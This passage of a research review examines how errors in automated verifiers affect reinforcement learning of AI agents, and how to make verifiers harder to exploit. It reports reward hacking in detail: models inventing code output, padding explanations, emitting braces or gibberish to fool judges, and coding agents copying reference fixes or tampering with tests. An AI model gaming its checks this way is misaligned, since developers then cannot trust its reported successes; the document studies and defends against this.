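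The results with full auditing are not surprising, because the audits reveal the true outcome of every response. The results with a quarter are more useful, since they required only 72 audits per run. However, over half of the accepted responses were errors at the start, so even a few audits were almost certain to find some. If only one accepted response in 1,000 were an error, 72 random audits would have a 7% chance of finding any. The audits were also never wrong, whereas people often disagree about whether an agent succeeded. Moya and colleagues also did not compare their method with the simpler remedy of setting the reward to 0 for every error an audit finds.

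### Random and systematic errors

In this theory, the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response, so an agent can learn to repeat an error that gets rewarded. Other researchers have studied verifiers that err at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the task or the response, such as a particular word.

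Suppose two verifiers both accept 10% of an agent's failed bookings. The first accepts each failure with a probability of 10%, whatever the agent did, so the agent can't raise that rate by failing in a different way. The second accepts every failure whose final report contains a confirmation number, which is true of 10% of failures at first. The agent can learn to invent a confirmation number every time, and the second verifier will then accept all its failures.

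Random errors weaken the training signal but don't change its direction as long as the verifier accepts correct work more often than incorrect work. With t and f again as the verifier's true and false positive rates, an agent with success rate p earns an average reward of f + (t − f)p. The constant f cancels when attempts at the same task are compared, which leaves a signal of size t − f. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports the resulting theoretical prediction that the agent learns more slowly if t is larger than f, learns nothing if they are equal, and gets worse if t is smaller.

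Several experiments support this prediction. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the test results of every attempt. When the share was 20%, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score after training with correct results. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

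This kind of noise is fairly mild, because reversing a whole group turns each attempt's advantage A into −A. If the probability of a reversal is v, the average advantage is

(1 − v)A − vA = (1 − 2v)A,

which is still 0.6A at 20% noise. Reversing the results of single attempts can instead put a failure above a success within the group. At only 10% noise, this lowered the best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for whole groups.

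Plesner and colleagues also redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so the model could not learn to exploit it. They state that their results do not cover lasting blind spots in a verifier. When they used language models as judges instead, the score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. The reward from the smaller judge kept rising while the true score fell.

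### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues introduced both kinds of error into an otherwise exact verifier. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, then tested them on new problems.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
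| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little harm here because the models could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the agent can't learn anything about that subject from its verdicts.

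Systematic false positives were much worse, but their effects differed widely. With "Certainly", the models opened their responses with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving because nearly every response earned the full reward. With "python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output, so training reinforced a bad way of doing arithmetic.

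To predict these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues measured a phrase's conditional advantage. They calculated each response's advantage with the exact verifier and averaged it over the responses that contained the phrase. A positive value means that these responses were more often correct than others. They then trained a model for each of 51 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

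| Phrase that earns a reward | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread even when they were rare, and performance levelled off too early. Training with the common phrase that appeared with wrong answers left the model repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. The rarer phrase that appeared with wrong answers did almost no harm, because the model learned to solve the problems without using it.

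These two factors roughly match the forces in Moya and colleagues' theory. A common error reinforces itself more strongly than a rare one, and a phrase that accompanies correct answers spreads through leakage. The theory also helps explain why "let me verify" did so little damage, since negative leakage can outweigh self-reinforcement while an error is still rare.

Using an exact verifier at every tenth step largely prevented the early levelling-off but did not stop the collapse with "python". Stopping that collapse required the exact verifier at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

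### False negatives and corrections for known error rates

Researchers disagree about whether random false negatives or random false positives do more damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the verdicts on school mathematics problems and found false negatives more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Rad and colleagues, who trained models to write code and found false positives more damaging. With t − f fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

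Both results are plausible, because which error does more harm seems to depend on the model. In the table of planted errors, random false positives reduced the Qwen model's performance slightly more than equally frequent false negatives did, while false negatives reduced the OLMo model's performance more than twice as much as false positives. False negatives may matter most when successes are rare. If an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts and makes four attempts at each task, it succeeds at least once on 59% of tasks. If the verifier rejects half of all successes, it accepts at least one on only 34% of tasks, and without false positives the other tasks provide no training signal.

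Real mathematics verifiers often produce false negatives, and most of these are systematic. *TinyV* (2025) traces them mainly to differences in language, formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that detecting and correcting false negatives during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Developers who know a verifier's error rates can also correct the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe two such methods by Cai and colleagues (2025). One needs both error rates and in effect applies the earlier correction for success rates to each reward r:

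corrected reward = (r − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct responses (t = 0.8) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2). The corrected reward is then 1.33 for an accepted response and −0.33 for a rejected one. Correct responses earn 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and incorrect ones earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after the division. When t − f is small, the corrected rewards become very noisy.

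The other method needs only the false negative rate, which a small model can estimate by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected answers. When the verifier wrongly rejected certain formats, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Neither correction is likely to stop an error that the agent has learned to trigger. In the example, an accepted error gets the same 1.33 as an accepted success, so the agent still has no reason to prefer the success. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against such errors. They also report that the second method failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates.

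### Why one error rate does not predict the result

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues' model could not learn to cause the random reversals, whereas Egashira and colleagues' models could learn to write "python". Cai and colleagues designed their corrections for errors that depend mainly on whether a response is correct, so the corrections can restore a signal that such errors have weakened. Even random errors can cause large losses. Gupta and Joshi cite losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in experiments with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty.

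Reducing a verifier's false positive rate can make the trained model worse. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right value. They then accepted only those on one side, which halved the range of accepted errors. The false positive rate was lower at the start of training, but the trained models did worse, probably because the verdicts now pushed them towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

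A verifier that ruins one agent can also be harmless to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the undeserved reward for writing it, which ruined the other two models, had no effect. When "python" earned that reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with the exact verifier.

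Verifiers of agents' work probably make mostly systematic errors. They tend to accept an agent's claim of success, and different judges often accept the same wrong answers. The findings on random noise are therefore little reassurance to developers. A false positive rate measured before training can also quickly become outdated. The rate is constant by definition when errors are random, but it rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps when Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted approximate answers.

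## What has happened when models were trained against imperfect verifiers?

To learn how a flawed verifier affects the model trained against it, researchers need a separate measure of the true outcome that isn't used in the reward. A program can provide this measure for small artificial tasks and simulated robots. For tasks on live websites, it usually comes from another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the verifier, so the most realistic experiments are the hardest to interpret.

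### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a program can compute the true score of everything the model writes. The model explains the decisions of an access system, a list of rules that allows or blocks an agent's requests to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, and the model names the ones responsible for the decision. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so the program can find which features settle each decision whatever values the others take.

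Let P be the share of the named features that matter, and R the share of the deciding features that the explanation names. Apart from deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the true score is

score = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that names exactly those three features gets a score of 1. If it names eight features, including those three, P is 3/8 and R is 1, so the score is 0.55.

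The researchers built seven kinds of verifier, each with one realistic flaw, and audited them before any training. They generated explanations that were faithful, incomplete, padded or wrong, and compared each verifier's scores with the true scores. The main result is the selection error, the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. This equals one minus the AUC, so 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

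They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. Before this training, the model's explanations had a true score of 0.731 on rule lists it never trained on. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
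| Rewards only R | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.09 | 0.865 |

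The weakened verifier mentioned earlier, whose score reached 0.94 while the true score fell, ignores superfluous features. The model learned to pad its explanations with them. By the end of the first run it named 7.5 features on average, up from 6.0, and by the end of the second it named 8.6, up from 5.1. The explanations still got slightly shorter, so a check on their length would have missed the padding.

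The verifier that checks only the decision gave nearly every explanation the maximum score. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the attempts being compared earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those steps. Random misreading did more damage than reversed test results did in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. One reason is that when each of ten features has a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85^10) contain at least one misreading.

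The outdated rules did no harm, even though removing a single rule can change 10% of all decisions. This verifier scored the explanations far too low but mostly ranked them correctly. This is expected if training compares attempts at the same task and errors in the overall level of the scores cancel out.

At the start of training, the language-model judge gave explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true average was 0.731, so the researchers expected the model being trained to exploit it. But the audit, which they ran on the training rules in this case, found that the judge ranked explanations fairly accurately, and the model ended up about as good as with exact rewards. This was a single run, though, and the judge's task was much easier than judging whether an agent booked the right table, because it only had to identify which features an explanation named and a program did the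 rest.

Across all the runs, the loss in true score compared with exact rewards was roughly

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produced an update.

The factor β was 2.3 times as large for verifiers that scored too high on average ("optimistic" in the paper) as for those that scored too low. This difference appears only after allowing for how badly each verifier ranked the explanations and how many steps it left without an update. Optimistic verifiers did not always do more damage. A verifier that ignored superfluous features and one that misread 15% of them each lowered the model's score by about 0.2 points.

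The researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. Training against the verifier that ignores superfluous features lowered the true score in all ten new runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the score fell by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the gap, such as numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it. The audit can therefore predict that a model will exploit a verifier, but not how much quality will be lost.

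One prediction about the size of the loss did hold. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost only 0.017 when it started training with a true score of 0.672, but lost 0.087 when it started at 0.764 after more preparation. A model may need some competence before it can exploit a verifier's flaw.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

An audit of ranking errors covers only the kinds of output its designers thought of. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that did better than its predecessor on ordinary answers but then failed on answers nobody had expected.

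Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with known solutions, so the verifier only had to decide whether the model's answer matched the reference. Fixed rules did this with a precision above 99% but rejected about 14% of correct answers. A small language model therefore rechecked every answer that the rules rejected. To measure how many answers were actually correct, the researchers had GPT-4o judge the model's answers to 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with people (κ = 0.93).

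The researchers had a standard 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck answers that the rules had rejected, then tried a version that they had fine-tuned for this job. On these answers, fine-tuning raised precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct answers accepted from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 iterations of training against the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose sharply and no longer matched GPT-4o's judgement. The model being trained had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish. Its accuracy then collapsed, which did not happen in training with the standard verifier or with the rules alone.

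Afterwards, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on both verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35.0% of answers that begin by asserting their own correctness, compared with 21.7% for the standard verifier, and 29.5% of empty symbols, compared with 23.6%. However, it accepted only 10.6% of gibberish, compared with 20.8%. The model never learned to exploit the standard verifier, even though that verifier accepted more than a fifth of both empty symbols and gibberish.

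How often a verifier accepts a trick therefore doesn't determine whether a model will learn it. Chance may play a part, because the model has to produce a deceptive answer before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which deceptive patterns from earlier papers a model exploits when trained against a given judge. The aim is to let developers screen judges before training.

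A developer could easily have limited the damage by saving the model regularly, checking each version independently and keeping a good one. At its best, the model trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 58.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 58.3% with the standard verifier and 55.1% with the rules alone.

Exploitation can also begin long before accuracy falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures it as the share of rubric requirements newly met during training, according to the training verifier, that a panel of other judges rejects. Of the two verifiers compared, the stronger agreed with the panel on 92% of judgements before training, and the weaker on 76–82%. Training with the stronger verifier reduced the share of rejected requirements, but the panel still rejected some throughout training, so the model was improving and exploiting the verifier at the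 same time.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* shows how far exploitation of a verifier can spread while success is rising. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already slightly open. Robometer, a learned reward model, estimates the probability of success from eight camera images of each attempt. The simulator records which drawers moved, so the researchers know the true outcome. They count an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer further open and does not complete the task.

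| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward model | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% |

Each trained row combines three to five training runs. The runs rewarded with the simulator's record are the main control. They used the same robot, task and training method but hardly changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures, so the learned rewards caused the increase. The verifier trained on labels from the simulator, which as mentioned earlier did not have this problem, was another control. In trials with a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

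The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. Success rose, and Robometer had an AUC of 0.85 on the robot's attempts before training. But that figure combines two very different kinds of failure. About 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, and for these the AUC was 0.54, close to chance. For the rest it was about 0.91:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

The robot opened the wrong drawer more often because such attempts scored well above its average attempt. If training maximises the score r minus a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each attempt a probability proportional to

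original probability × e^(r/β).

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for the attempts it competes with. On the drawer task, it competes with all the robot's attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, but only 0.32 for all attempts, since the robot usually achieved very little. Both outcomes therefore became more common, while attempts in which little happened became rarer. The slightly higher score for successes was not enough to stop wrong-drawer failures from increasing.

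A booking agent could develop the same problem if most of its failed attempts end at a login page. A table booked for the wrong Friday would then score far above the average attempt. Training would make such bookings more common, even if the verifier scored correct bookings slightly higher, and the agent's success rate could rise at the same time.

Stronger optimisation can also reduce success. In two runs with a more restricted training method, the robot concentrated on the attempts that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and the success rate fell, as in ordinary over-optimisation.

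The rule about average scores needs only attempts by the untrained robot, so researchers can use it to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The researchers predicted that training with Robometer would make the robot stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements. The rate of stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The rule was right in all nine comparisons of this kind, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions before training.

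Each check took between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a training run. But the check can't detect an exploit that never occurs before training, or one that nobody thought to label separately.

The last row of the table shows a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction does not mention to its starting position and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images, so the robot gains nothing by moving the wrong drawer.

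Other learned rewards fail more visibly. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task with a general vision-language model as the judge. The judge often reported success too early, and the reward it gave rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, which a developer tracking true success would have noticed at once.

### Coding agents: longer web pages and copied fixes

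*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team on training coding agents, describes exploitation on tasks closer to everyday software work. In one experiment, two static judges scored web pages written by a model in training, one from the page's appearance and the other partly from its source code. The model wrote more and more code for layout and behaviour because longer code earned higher scores.

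A third judge tested the page by using it. A language model planned a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, and a program carried them out in a browser. The judge then scored images of what happened, together with the source code, against a rubric. Buttons and menus now had to work when used, so adding code was no longer enough to score well. With this judge, the code did not keep getting longer, and the trained model got higher test scores than with either static judge.

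In a separate test, static judges with a detailed rubric ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons between pages. Agreement on individual pages matters more for training than the overall ranking of models, so comparing only the rankings could have made the static approach look safe.

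In the team's human evaluation, an agent's score also rose from 78 to 84 after fine-tuning on pages that the interactive judge had selected, each as the best of four attempts. This is good evidence that the judge can select training data, but it doesn't show how reliable the judge would remain under long reinforcement learning.

In another experiment, agents fixed bugs and were rewarded for passing tests. Tests are executable checks, not learned verifiers, but agents can exploit them in a similar way. These tests checked only the final code, so they couldn't distinguish a fix the agent found itself from one it copied from the project's website. In training, 4.3% of trajectories retrieved an existing solution, and 72% of these passed the tests, compared with 60% of all trajectories. Agents that tampered with the testing system passed only 41% of the time, but they may have tried it mainly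 on hard tasks, so this doesn't prove that tampering was useless.

The team added a monitor that searched each trajectory for suspicious actions, such as looking up the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. At regular intervals during training, an AI reviewer examined recent trajectories for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-Bench.

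| Outcome | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total, which is the sum of the first two rows, fell by nearly 8 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the agent that copied more fixes. This is a practical example of Moya and colleagues' theoretical result that a verifier's accepted errors cannot be detected from its own verdicts.

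The 20-point rise in clean successes is less certain, because the same monitor was used to penalise the agent in training and to classify successes as clean. The agent may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, and successes that relied on them would count as clean. The figure for the other agent may be too low, since it might have fixed some of the bugs even if it hadn't taken the shortcuts that the monitor detected. A review of the trajectories by people, or by a monitor not used in training, would give a fairer comparison.

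### Web, phone and desktop agents

The experiments closest to this report's subject train agents on whole trajectories that a learned verifier accepts or rejects. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on about 2,200 live-website tasks. They compared three judges: GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model without special training, and another 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on GPT-4.1's judgements of 12,500 trajectories.

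The reward rose higher with the untrained judge than with the other two, but the agent's success rate on Online-Mind2Web was substantially lower. Reward and success rate did not diverge in this way with the other judges. Before reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded on an average of 52.0% of tasks across three benchmarks. Afterwards, it succeeded on 68.4% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 68.3% with the trained judge, which saved about $545 per run.

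Training made this verifier more reliable as a reward, whereas fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' verifier less reliable. The training data may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used a wide range of agents' trajectories from live websites, which probably included many of the failures that their verifier later had to assess. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier mainly to reason more briefly, and its training data may not have included anything like a lone brace.

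Exploitation could have gone undetected, because the benchmarks also use language-model judges to measure success. Online-Mind2Web uses WebJudge, and Xue and colleagues report that even its most precise version reached only 82% precision on trajectories from other benchmarks. If the agent learned to produce failures that GPT-4.1 accepts, WebJudge may accept many of them too. No human labels of the trained agent's trajectories are available to rule this out.

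Training against a good judge could still fail under some settings. Yang and colleagues normally used each batch of trajectories for two rounds of updates. When they used three, the reward stayed high, but the success rate peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to updating the agent on trajectories that no longer reflected its behaviour.

In *GSAR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a stricter test, because fixed rules measured the final success rate. They trained phone agents with a verifier that sees a screenshot of the completed task, with the relevant elements marked. On the 116 tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark, the agent's success rate was 26.7% before training, 30.2% after training with this verifier, and 32.8% after training with the rules themselves. These figures correspond to 31, 35 and 38 tasks, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.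 The verifier's rewards followed nearly the same course as those from the rules, and there was no sign of exploitation.

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with an existing judge, StepCritic, which has no picture of the completed task. It rarely rejected successes but accepted many failures, so its rewards were too high, and the agents ended up weaker. Zhang and colleagues blame the false positives, but StepCritic was also less accurate overall. It was correct in 77% of its verdicts, compared with 92% for their own verifier on the same base model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false positives.

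Other projects report gains without studying the verifier's errors in detail. *WebGym* (2026) trained a web agent on trajectories judged successful, and the agent improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on test tasks. *Weblica* (2026) used GPT-4o to reward web agents after finding that the model's verdicts agreed with people's 88% of the time. Such a check is useful, but Huang and colleagues' results show that agreement on ordinary attempts is weak evidence of how a judge will respond to the attempts that training produces.

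*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) tests whether correcting for a judge's known error rates helps. For an agent trained on several operating systems together, the correction raised the success rate slightly, from 12.9% to 14.4% on macOS tasks, 38.3% to 40.3% on Windows tasks and 38.5% to 39.9% on OSWorld. Training a separate agent for each operating system without the correction did better on OSWorld, at 41.8%.

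*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, reports that an agent learned to exploit the benchmark's verifier when it was used as a reward. In search tasks, the agent has to perform only one action that changes anything, such as sending the answer. The agent learned to fill this action with increasingly complex strings of code, which led the language model checking the content to accept wrong answers. Adding a general check on style stopped the exploit.

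### Must verifiers improve along with agents?

The Qwen team concludes from its experiments that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents become more capable, so developers must keep improving their verifiers. Users never specify everything they want, so any verifier checks only part of it. Training rewards the agent for exploiting whatever the verifier leaves out, and a more capable agent can find more ways to do so.

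The team's experiments don't fully test this conclusion. Updating the monitor during training may well have helped, but the report doesn't compare the updated monitor with one whose list stayed the same. The report also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. This rules out a perfect general verifier of code, but not a fixed verifier that is good enough for a particular agent and set of tasks.

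The other experiments provide better support. The better-prepared Phi model exploited a flaw that had hardly affected the weaker one. Stronger agents' failures are also more likely to pass a given check, as Iyengar found with programming tests. Fixed rules can also become too strict. Huang and colleagues found that their rules rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems and wrote answers in less predictable forms. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* warns that error rates measured at the start may no longer apply once an agent reaches different screens.

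But several fixed verifiers remained useful for an entire training run, including GPT-4.1 on live websites and Zhang and colleagues' verifier on phones. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the runs lasted, because Huang and colleagues' mathematics verifier also looked sound for about 450 iterations. If they had stopped at 400, they would have reported a more accurate verifier and no exploitation.

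## What makes a verifier harder to exploit?

An agent can exploit a verifier only if the verifier accepts some kind of failure and the agent produces that failure often enough for training to reinforce it. Most remedies are meant to make accepted failures rarer, while others limit how far training can move the agent towards them.

### Testing with near misses

Before training begins, a developer can test the verifier on failures that closely resemble successes. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgentSynth* with a verifier modelled on WebJudge. They altered desktop trajectories that people had confirmed as successes. Some changes made the task fail, such as saving a file under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder. Others were harmless, such as resizing a window. The verifier accepted 94% of the harmless variants but also 12% of the failed ones.

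A verifier with a perfect result on such a test could still be unsafe to train against, because the test covers only failures its designers thought of, while an agent in training tries many others. The average can also hide a serious weakness. If the accepted 12% all involve the wrong folder, an agent that learns to use that folder will be wrong every time and still earn the reward.

The test also says nothing about how often the agent would produce each failure. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* measures this with a pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect per training step:

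exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

Suppose each training step has 256 responses. If the model produces a trick once in 1,000 responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the trick's exposure is 0.23 accepted responses per step. A second trick that the judge accepts only 30% of the time has an exposure of 1.5 if the model produces it once in 50 responses. The model should learn the second trick first, although the first would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

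The researchers checked this by training a small Qwen model on mathematics problems against seven judges. The model exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. The model exploited judges only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only response in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage.

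Exposure also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier failed in training when the standard one did not. The two verifiers had accepted empty symbols at similar average rates, but the fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the standard one on 13%. In the new experiments, the model exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the standard verifier in one of three.

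In these experiments, the model rarely produced the tricks by itself (only 19 of about 175,000 responses contained one), so the researchers planted them in the fine-tuning data. Without the planted examples, the model did not exploit the verifier in 300 training steps. Longer training or a more capable agent might still uncover tricks other than the 14 the researchers tracked.

Developers can also automate the search for weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find responses that fool a reward model, then adds them to that model's training data. The retrained reward models were harder to exploit, and training with them produced better language models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to earn high scores while avoiding detection by another. These searches resemble what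 happens in training more closely than a fixed list of near misses does, but they can still miss a failure that the actual agent finds.

### Combining exact checks with judgement

A verifier leaves less room for exploitation if a program decides everything that has an exact answer. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes the verifier behind the Gaia2 benchmark. For each task, an annotator records the shortest sequence of actions that changes the simulated phone's data in the right way. The verifier ignores searches and other actions that only read data. It then works as follows:

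1. It checks that the agent used each data-changing tool as many times as the annotator did.
2. It matches the agent's actions to the annotator's. Details such as which email the agent replied to must be identical, while a language model decides whether free text is equivalent.
3. It checks that the actions happened in a permitted order and, where the task requires it, at the right time.

On 450 human-labelled trajectories, this combined verifier had a precision of 0.99 and accepted 95% of the successes. The same language model, given all the actions and criteria in a single prompt, had a precision of 0.53 and accepted 83% of the successes. These figures imply that the combined verifier accepted less than 1% of the failures, while the single-prompt judge accepted about a third.

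The method assumes that each task has only one correct set of changes. An agent fails if it sends the right message through the wrong messaging app, and it would also fail if it booked a table through OpenTable when the annotator used Resy.

An agent exploited an early version of this verifier with strings of code until the developers added a style check. In those search tasks, little could be checked exactly, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the language model. The 450 labelled trajectories came from ordinary runs on the benchmark, so the precision of 0.99 doesn't show how well the verifier would judge an agent trained against it.

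*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) relies almost entirely on programs to verify agents' work. A coding agent wrote its checkers for 33 desktop applications. The checkers read saved files, databases and settings directly, so they can detect errors that barely show on the screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. On 120 tasks, the checkers agreed with human verdicts 113 times, while a language-model judge agreed with them 95 times.

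Wei and colleagues revise the checkers by comparing their verdicts with a language model's. A strong agent attempts fairly easy tasks, and the checker and the language model both judge the result. When they disagree, the system determines which is wrong and repairs the checker if necessary. Of 450 test tasks, 159 produced a disagreement, and the checker was at fault in 76. The system repaired 68 of these within three rounds. Agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

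This procedure examines only disagreements between the checker and the language model, so it can't find errors they share. Some requirements are also hard to check with a program, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with such requirements from the benchmark.

Even a correct check of the final state may reward an agent for reaching it in the wrong way. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents retrieved the reference solution during training instead of solving the task. The developers disabled Git commands, hid the project's version history and blocked most network access. Unlike a penalty from a monitor, such as the Qwen team's, these restrictions work even when nobody detects the attempt. However, they can't be used if the agent needs the same access to do its job.

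### Gathering fresh evidence

A verifier that only reads screenshots can't check facts they don't show, so VeriCUA lets its verifier act in the environment after the agent has finished. A judge model writes three to five criteria and marks each as met, violated or unresolved. If it can't reach a verdict, it calls a second model, the probe, to inspect the live environment for up to 15 steps, and it can do this twice.

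The choice of what to inspect matters. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed speaker notes. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, had the probe compare every slide, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes, and it found one, which was enough to establish failure.

Only the judge is trained. It first imitates about 1,270 successful verifications by the language model Kimi-K2.6, then learns by reinforcement from its own attempts on OSWorld tasks, with the benchmark's scripts as the truth. The reward depends on whether it used the probe:

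| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge is right with probability q without the probe and q′ with it, its expected rewards are 1.7q − 0.7 and q′ − 0.3, respectively. Once q exceeds about 0.82, using the probe lowers the expected reward even if it would guarantee a correct verdict. The judge therefore learns to skip the probe in such cases and accept some risk of error.

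The next table shows how often the verdicts matched the scripts. All the judges used the same probe on each benchmark, and training used only OSWorld.

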